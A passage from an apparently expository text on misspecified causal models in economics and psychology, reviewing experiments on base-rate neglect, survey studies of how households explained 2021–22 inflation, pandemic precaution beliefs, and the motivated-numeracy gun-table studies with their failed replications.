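The imaginary stallholder pays attention to every sale, but real people often don't make full use of feedback. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel studied this in *Mental Models and Learning* (2024) using base-rate neglect, the tendency to interpret evidence without considering how common the thing it points to was in the first place.

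Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and that a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not a patient is ill. Among 1,000 patients, 80 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 180 of the 900 who are healthy. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 31% chance of being ill (80 out of 260), but someone who neglects the base rate would put the chance at 80%.

Feedback could in principle correct this. If we saw 200 patients one at a time and learned whether each was ill, we would see about 52 positive tests, and about 16 of those patients would have the disease. Someone who expected 80% of the patients with positive tests to be ill would have predicted about 42. They could notice such a large gap by counting, without understanding Bayes' rule.

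In a 2020 version of the paper, Esponda and colleagues report that most subjects began by neglecting the base rate, and that learning was slow and still only partial after 200 rounds of feedback. In a control treatment, people could learn from feedback just as well but could not start out with this mistake, which helps separate the effect of a wrong model from a general difficulty in learning from experience. In the published version, Esponda and colleagues conclude that mistakes are more likely to last when they come from a mental model that misses or misrepresents something important. Such a model makes people confident in their first answers, so they engage less with the feedback and learn less from it.

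This problem is different from that of the stallholder, who uses all the data but chooses a price that hides the error. In the medical test example, the evidence is visible and doesn't depend on what we guess. Anyone who kept count of how often positive patients were ill would reach the right answer, even without knowing why it was right. Berk–Nash equilibrium describes what people believe after they have fitted their model to the data, so it can't explain why some people barely use the data.

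In an early working paper, Esponda and colleagues report that displaying a summary of the feedback so far made subjects' beliefs much more accurate and eliminated base-rate neglect. The summary only tallied what subjects had already seen, but this spared them the counting and made the conflict between their beliefs and the evidence hard to overlook.

People don't necessarily apply what they learn from feedback to the next problem. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023), in *Mental Models and Transfer Learning*, studied the principle that good news should raise our estimate and bad news should lower it. Base-rate neglect can lead people to violate this principle. In the medical example, someone who neglects the base rate would put the chance of disease at 20% after a negative test, which is above the 10% base rate. The right answer is about 3%. Most subjects violated the principle at first and eventually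 adjusted after feedback, but there was only weak evidence that they carried the lesson over to the same kind of problem with different numbers.

A better causal explanation can also reduce base-rate neglect. Ambuehl and colleagues mention a study by Krynski and Tenenbaum that used a well-known problem about mammograms. People were less likely to neglect the base rate when they were told that harmless cysts could also cause positive results. Without that explanation, cancer is the only apparent cause of a positive result.

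Experience outside the laboratory doesn't always correct a model that omits something important. Fréchette and colleagues cite a study by Hanna and colleagues of experienced seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who produced less than they could have because they didn't realise that the size of the pods they planted mattered. Like the stallholder, they could have tried different sizes and compared the harvests, but first they would have had to suspect that size was worth recording.

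### Testing and replacing a model

Some theories allow people to abandon a wrong model. In Cuimin Ba's theory, a person compares their current model with rivals and switches when a rival fits the accumulated data better by more than some threshold. If a stallholder alternated between prices of £7 and £9 and considered the true model, its advantage in fit would keep growing, so they would eventually switch to it however high the threshold was.

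But a stallholder who had settled on £8 might never switch. At that price, the true model and the wrong one both predict average sales of 8, so further sales can't help the stallholder tell them apart. Any other rival model is also unlikely to look much better by luck. If a model gives the right probabilities for everything its user sees, the chance that a given rival will ever fit new data 20 times as well is at most 5%. So a person who is willing to replace their model may still not find the true one. They may also need to try actions that look like mistakes under their current model.

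Ba's theory also assumes that people have a rival model in mind and keep track of how well each model fits. The experiments on base-rate neglect suggest that confident people often don't make this comparison until somebody summarises the evidence. They can change their minds quickly after that, which fits better with a theory in which people replace their model than with one in which they never question it.

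Psychologists have proposed that people usually revise parts of a causal model instead of replacing it. In a theory that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, a person holds one causal diagram at a time and reconsiders only a few of its arrows after each new observation, giving more weight to recent evidence. This would explain why people rarely jump to a very different structure, and it would also make early impressions hard to change. Fréchette and colleagues cite an experiment by Grass and colleagues in which people saw more variables over time. The participants' final models still depended strongly on the ones they had formed from the first few variables.

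An added assumption can also protect the original mistake. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients who took a medicine recovered, and so did 16 of 20 who didn't take it. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, but people who see data like these typically conclude that the medicine works. Ambuehl and colleagues report that Ng and colleagues (2026) found one reason. In a similar scenario, participants assumed without prompting that the untreated patients had stronger immunity or milder illness. If that were true, the medicine could be effective despite the equal recovery rates. The assumption may well be reasonable for real patients, since doctors tend to treat those who are more ill. A trial that assigned the medicine at random could refute it, but more records like these could not, however many there were.

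## Interpretations of inflation, the pandemic and gun control

Most of the experiments so far used coloured counters, triangles or invented companies so that nobody would bring in outside beliefs. On subjects like inflation and gun control, people already have explanations, and often a political side. Studies of these subjects can show whether an offered interpretation still influences people, although researchers usually don't know the true data-generating process.

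### How people explained inflation

US inflation is typically between 1.5% and 2.5% a year, but by November 2021 it had reached 6.2%. In *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) gave people these figures and asked them to explain in their own words why inflation had risen. The first survey covered 1,029 US households and 111 academic economists who had published on macroeconomics. Four more surveys of about 1,000 households each followed, the last in May 2022.

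Research assistants turned each answer into a causal diagram. They worked from a list of possible causes and drew an arrow wherever an answer stated or implied that one thing had led to another. If someone blamed the pandemic for shortages of both goods and workers, for example, the assistants drew two chains: pandemic → supply chain issues → inflation, and pandemic → labour shortage → inflation. Two assistants coded each answer separately. When one drew an arrow, the other drew the same arrow 77% of the time, and someone then reviewed their disagreements.

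Households gave simpler explanations than economists, and different ones:

| November 2021 | Households | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of arrows | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Named a supply-side cause (goods became scarcer or costlier to produce) | 57% | 90% |
| Named a demand-side cause (people wanted to buy more) | 32% | 84% |
| Government spending | 17% | 50% |
| Loose monetary policy | 5% | 38% |
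| Government mismanagement | 32% | 1% |
| Price gouging by companies | 8% | 0% |

Households also disagreed along party lines. Republicans were 38 percentage points more likely to blame government mismanagement, and Democrats were 26 points more likely to blame the pandemic.

Andre and colleagues take households' disagreement with economists and with each other as a sign that many households have a misspecified model. But a short answer may be incomplete rather than wrong, since someone who writes only about supply chains may not have thought of government spending. When the researchers asked 384 people the same question again three days later, the causes people named the first and second time had a correlation of 0.63, so the answers were fairly stable but not fixed. The economists also disagreed among themselves. Supply chain problems, the cause they named most often, appeared in only 58%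 of their answers.

Explanations also changed quickly with events. Almost no household mentioned Russia and Ukraine before the invasion of February 2022, but 28% did in March. Over the same period, the share who mentioned energy rose from 12% to 28%. These changes may well have been sensible, because the war was a new cause of high prices.

### From an explanation to a forecast

An explanation of past inflation can change what people expect in the future. In Andre and colleagues' theory, a forecast depends on how much inflation a person attributes to each cause and on how long the person expects that cause to last. Expected inflation in the next period is

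ψ₁ρ₁z₁ + ψ₂ρ₂z₂ + …,

where z is the current size of a cause, ψ is the effect the person thinks it has on inflation, and ρ is the share of it that the person expects to remain.

Suppose inflation is 8%, and two people agree that 80% of the effect of high energy prices will remain next year, but only 20% of the effect of pent-up demand (people spending what they saved during lockdowns). The first attributes six percentage points of inflation to energy and two to pent-up demand, and so expects 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2% inflation next year. The second attributes two points to energy and six to pent-up demand, and expects 2.8%.

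The researchers tested this idea in two experiments, with 2,397 people in April 2022 and 1,069 in June. They gave randomly chosen people different explanations of the inflation so far, none of which mentioned the future, and then asked for a forecast of inflation over the next 12 months. They asked again a day later, when a little over half of the people in the first experiment and about two thirds of those in the second came back.

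| Explanation | Compared with | Average forecast in the comparison group | Difference at first, in points | Difference a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pent-up demand (April) | No explanation | 8.3% | −0.71 | −0.63 |
| Energy crisis (April) | No explanation | 8.3% | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Loose monetary policy (June) | Energy crisis | 9.4% | −0.40 | −0.62 |

The monetary explanation should lower forecasts because the central bank had already raised interest rates by June, and most people in a separate survey knew this. For this explanation, the first difference is barely statistically significant, but the difference a day later is clearer.

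People remembered the explanations and repeated them. In April, about 40% of those who had read about pent-up demand mentioned it the next day, compared with only 3% of those who had received no explanation. The energy explanation raised mentions of energy by 29 points but left forecasts unchanged, so an interpretation can change how people explain the past without changing what they expect. Perhaps people already expected energy prices to stay high, or the energy explanation replaced others whose effects seemed just as lasting.

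A third experiment, with 997 people, comes closest to the laboratory designs because people with different explanations received the same new information. Half of them first read that government spending had caused much of the inflation, and the other half read about energy. Each person then saw one of two real forecasts by professional forecasters, either that federal spending would fall by 4% over the next year or that it would rise by 6%. The following table shows how much higher people's own expectations were after the high forecast than after the low one:

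| Explanation read first | Expected growth in government spending | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending | +4.7 points | +1.79 points |
| Energy crisis | +6.8 points | +0.34 points (not significant) |

Both groups believed the forecast, but only the group that had read that spending causes inflation concluded that it mattered for inflation. This is strong evidence that a causal explanation affects how people use new data, even on a subject they had been hearing about for months. At most 11% of people in any of these experiments guessed what the researchers were testing, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the results.

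However, the experiments don't show that people accept wrong interpretations. The researchers truthfully presented each explanation as one that experts had given, and quoted some of them. Readers therefore learned about expert opinion as well as a causal story, and it may have been reasonable for them to take that opinion into account.

Andre and colleagues also modeled how such beliefs could affect the economy. If households and firms start attributing 20% of inflation to loose monetary policy instead of 10%, and correspondingly less to low productivity, which lasts longer, they expect inflation to fade sooner. Firms then raise prices less, and actual inflation falls by 0.27 percentage points. Like the stallholder's price, the belief changes the data that people later see. But this figure comes from a calibrated model, and nobody has measured such an effect.

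Explanations can also shift beliefs on a more politically charged subject. In *Narratives and opinion polarization*, Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues (2024) gave Americans one of two media accounts of Covid-19's origin, a laboratory error or natural causes. Both accounts influenced people's beliefs about the origin.

### Beliefs that rose and fell with the pandemic

*Competing Narratives in Action* (Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial, 2024) tracked how beliefs changed outside an experiment, using a panel of 8,628 US adults who answered up to 29 surveys between March 2020 and July 2021. The surveys asked how effective various precautions were "for keeping you safe from coronavirus". At least once, 65% of people changed their minds about whether avoiding restaurants and bars was effective, and the average was 3.6 changes per person. People were more likely to think it effective when they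 saw a higher risk of infection. Of those who thought it effective, 81% avoided restaurants, compared with 26% of the others.

Angrisani and colleagues explain the switching with a version of the best-case rule. Everyone knows how widespread the virus is, but there are two causal models of infection. In one, avoiding restaurants lowers the risk. In the other, it has no effect, so people who believe this model expect the average risk whatever they do. Some people always believe the first model, while the rest pick whichever model gives them the better prospect.

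Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the risk of infection is 4% for people who avoid restaurants and 6% for those who don't, and that half the population avoids them. The average risk is then 5%. Suppose also that one person finds staying away as unpleasant as an extra 1.5 points of risk. If they always believed the first model, they would stay away, because doing so lowers their risk by two points. If they are hopeful, they compare 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 under the first model with 5 under the second, and so decide that restaurants make no difference. If a new wave doubles all the risks, they compare 8 + 1.5 = 9.5 with 10, and so decide that avoiding restaurants does lower their risk, and stay away.

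If the new belief leads 80% of people to stay away during the wave, the average risk falls to 8.8%, and the second model becomes more attractive again. Both beliefs therefore persist in the population, much as the two views of a hawkish policy did in Eliaz and Spiegler's theory.

The model reproduces the general rise and fall of beliefs and behaviour, and Angrisani and colleagues say it fits "remarkably well". But the formal test, which compares the model's predictions with the share of people who avoided restaurants in each of 12 months, provides little support for hopeful beliefs in particular. The model explains 62.2% of the variation, while a simpler one in which everybody always believes in the precaution explains 61.7%. The model also originally predicted too little avoidance, because people thought their risk was much higher than actual infection rates implied. The researchers had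 to scale up the benefit of staying away to match the average levels.

The simpler model can't explain why beliefs changed, but other accounts can. People may have thought the question asked how much a precaution would help them at that moment, and that benefit falls when few people are infected. The researchers tested this possibility with other precautions. About 75% of respondents called the tetanus vaccine effective even after reading that an unvaccinated person's risk was about 1 in 8.5 million. Respondents also rated condoms about as effective for someone with one casual partner as for someone with ten. These results make this explanation less likely, but people may think differently about restaurants, where the danger depends on how many other customers are infected.

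Circumstances and messages also changed during the pandemic. By spring 2021, many people had received a vaccine and could reasonably think that avoiding restaurants added little protection. News coverage and official warnings probably became more urgent during each wave. People who went back to restaurants for other reasons may also have changed their beliefs to justify going.

Among people who didn't follow mainstream television news, the estimates imply that the odds of switching were about 35% higher for those who followed both Fox News and public health officials than for those who followed only the officials. Conflicting interpretations may have caused the switching, but people who were already unsure may also have looked at more sources.

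### One table about skin cream or guns

In an experiment on political reasoning, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 US adults a table with the same four numbers but different labels. For some, the table showed whether patients' rashes had improved with or without a new skin cream. For others, it showed whether crime had fallen in cities with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of each group, so the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban went with better results and sometimes that it went with worse ones.

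The following made-up numbers show why the task is difficult:

| | Rash improved, or crime fell | Rash got worse, or crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| With the cream or ban | 200 | 100 |
| Without it | 80 | 20 |

Fewer patients improved with the cream (67%) than without it (80%). The cream seems to work because the largest number in the table is in the top left corner. In the experiment, 59% of people gave the wrong answer.

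People who did better on a nine-question test of numerical reasoning also did better with the skin-cream table, where political views made no meaningful difference. With the gun table, people were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points for people who got three test questions right and 45 points for those who got seven right. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who are good with numbers check a first impression carefully only when it conflicts with the views of their political group.

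Several studies have failed to support the claim that numerical ability widens the political gap. The original estimate was also imprecise, a difference of 20 points with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 36. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested 746 Western Europeans with data about immigration. It found that people's views affected how they read the data, but did not find a larger effect among the most numerate. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists several other studies that failed to find that numeracy widens the gap, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021).

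Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether one early failed replication was a convincing test. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) took concerns about the earlier replications into account and used a large US probability sample, but still found no such link. The claim that political views can affect how people read a table therefore seems safer than the claim that skill with numbers makes the problem worse.

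It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from a wish to protect one's political identity. Someone with good reason to think that gun bans reduce crime may suspect an error in a table that seems to show the opposite, and recheck it. This rechecking can produce the same pattern as loyalty to a political group.

Misreading a table is different from reading it correctly through another causal model. The subjects had to say which cities were more likely to see crime fall, and the four numbers determine the answer. With the numbers above, the answer "the cities with a ban" is demonstrably wrong.

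But someone could read the table correctly and still deny that the ban made things worse. They might think that cities pass bans when crime is already rising, and that the rise then continues. In that model, rising crime causes both the ban and the later increase (ban ← rising crime → later crime). This person accepts all four numbers and disagrees only about what another city should expect from a ban. The table can't settle that disagreement, but data on crime before the bans could help.

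The experiment can't completely separate the two, because some people may have reported what they think gun bans do instead of what the table showed. Researchers could find out by asking everyone both questions. In the Zurich experiment, which had no political content, political views made no significant difference.

### Rival stories about real topics

In their last treatment, in January 2025, Charles and Kendall asked 200 Republicans and Democrats directly about causal models of political and everyday subjects. These were the people who rated real-world chains as slightly easier to think of than colliders. But when asked for up to three examples of each, they gave 2.33 chains and 2.23 colliders on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

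The same people then read a chain story and a collider story about each of ten subjects, including taxes, antibiotics and space exploration. In the chain story about guns, arming citizens puts guns in criminals' hands, which makes the public less safe. In the collider story, arming citizens makes the public safer by protecting against criminals who have guns. People reported how often they thought each story was true in the real world.

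In 94% of the 2,000 pairs of answers, people gave both stories some weight. Which story they favoured depended on the subject, so not everyone was simply answering 50/50. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on most subjects, with the clear exception of guns, where Democrats leaned towards the chain and Republicans towards the collider.

Charles and Kendall see this as further evidence that people weight several models instead of adopting one. However, both stories can be true at once. More guns could reach criminals and also help other people defend themselves, and a single diagram could contain both effects. A story can also be true in one country and false in another. Charles and Kendall acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely for subjects such as space exploration.

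The stories in at least one pair also differ in more than structure. In the collider story, social media improves mental health "by reducing feelings of alienation from others". This reads most naturally as another chain (social media → less alienation → better mental health), with the opposite effect from the first. Someone who gives weight to both stories may just be unsure whether social media makes people feel more or less alone.

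These subjects saw no data and made no choices, so the treatment can't show how they would interpret a table about guns or what policy they would choose. It does suggest that most people don't treat real causal questions as a choice between stories, even when they have strong political views.

### What is missing outside the laboratory

Surveys can uncover explanations that no experimenter would have thought to offer, such as the many things households blamed for inflation. They can also show which groups hold these explanations and how fast they spread, but it is much harder to tell from a survey what effects they have.

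In the inflation surveys, for example, households that blamed government mismanagement expected inflation over the next year to be 1.2 percentage points higher than other households did, after adjusting for political views and several other characteristics. The explanation may have made them pessimistic, but people who were already pessimistic may have looked for someone to blame. Together, the coded explanations accounted for about 10% of the variation in forecasts for the next year. The experiments show that part of such a link can be causal, but they measured only forecasts. Andre and colleagues leave open how far explanations affect everyday decisions such as how much to save.

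Estimates of the harm done by wrong beliefs have a similar problem. Angrisani and colleagues calculate that infections would have been 2.5% to 4.6% lower if everyone had believed in all eight precautions they studied. This calculation assumes that people who took a precaution had fewer infections because of it. Yet in the same data, people who washed their hands had somewhat higher odds of infection than those who didn't, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Handwashing presumably doesn't cause Covid-19, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. The same could be true for the other precautions.

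To tell which adoption rule people follow, researchers would also need to know what data each person had seen and which models they had considered. In laboratory experiments, researchers supply both. Survey answers would look the same whether someone who stopped avoiding restaurants in early 2021 had chosen the more comforting model or the one that better fit what they had seen of the pandemic.
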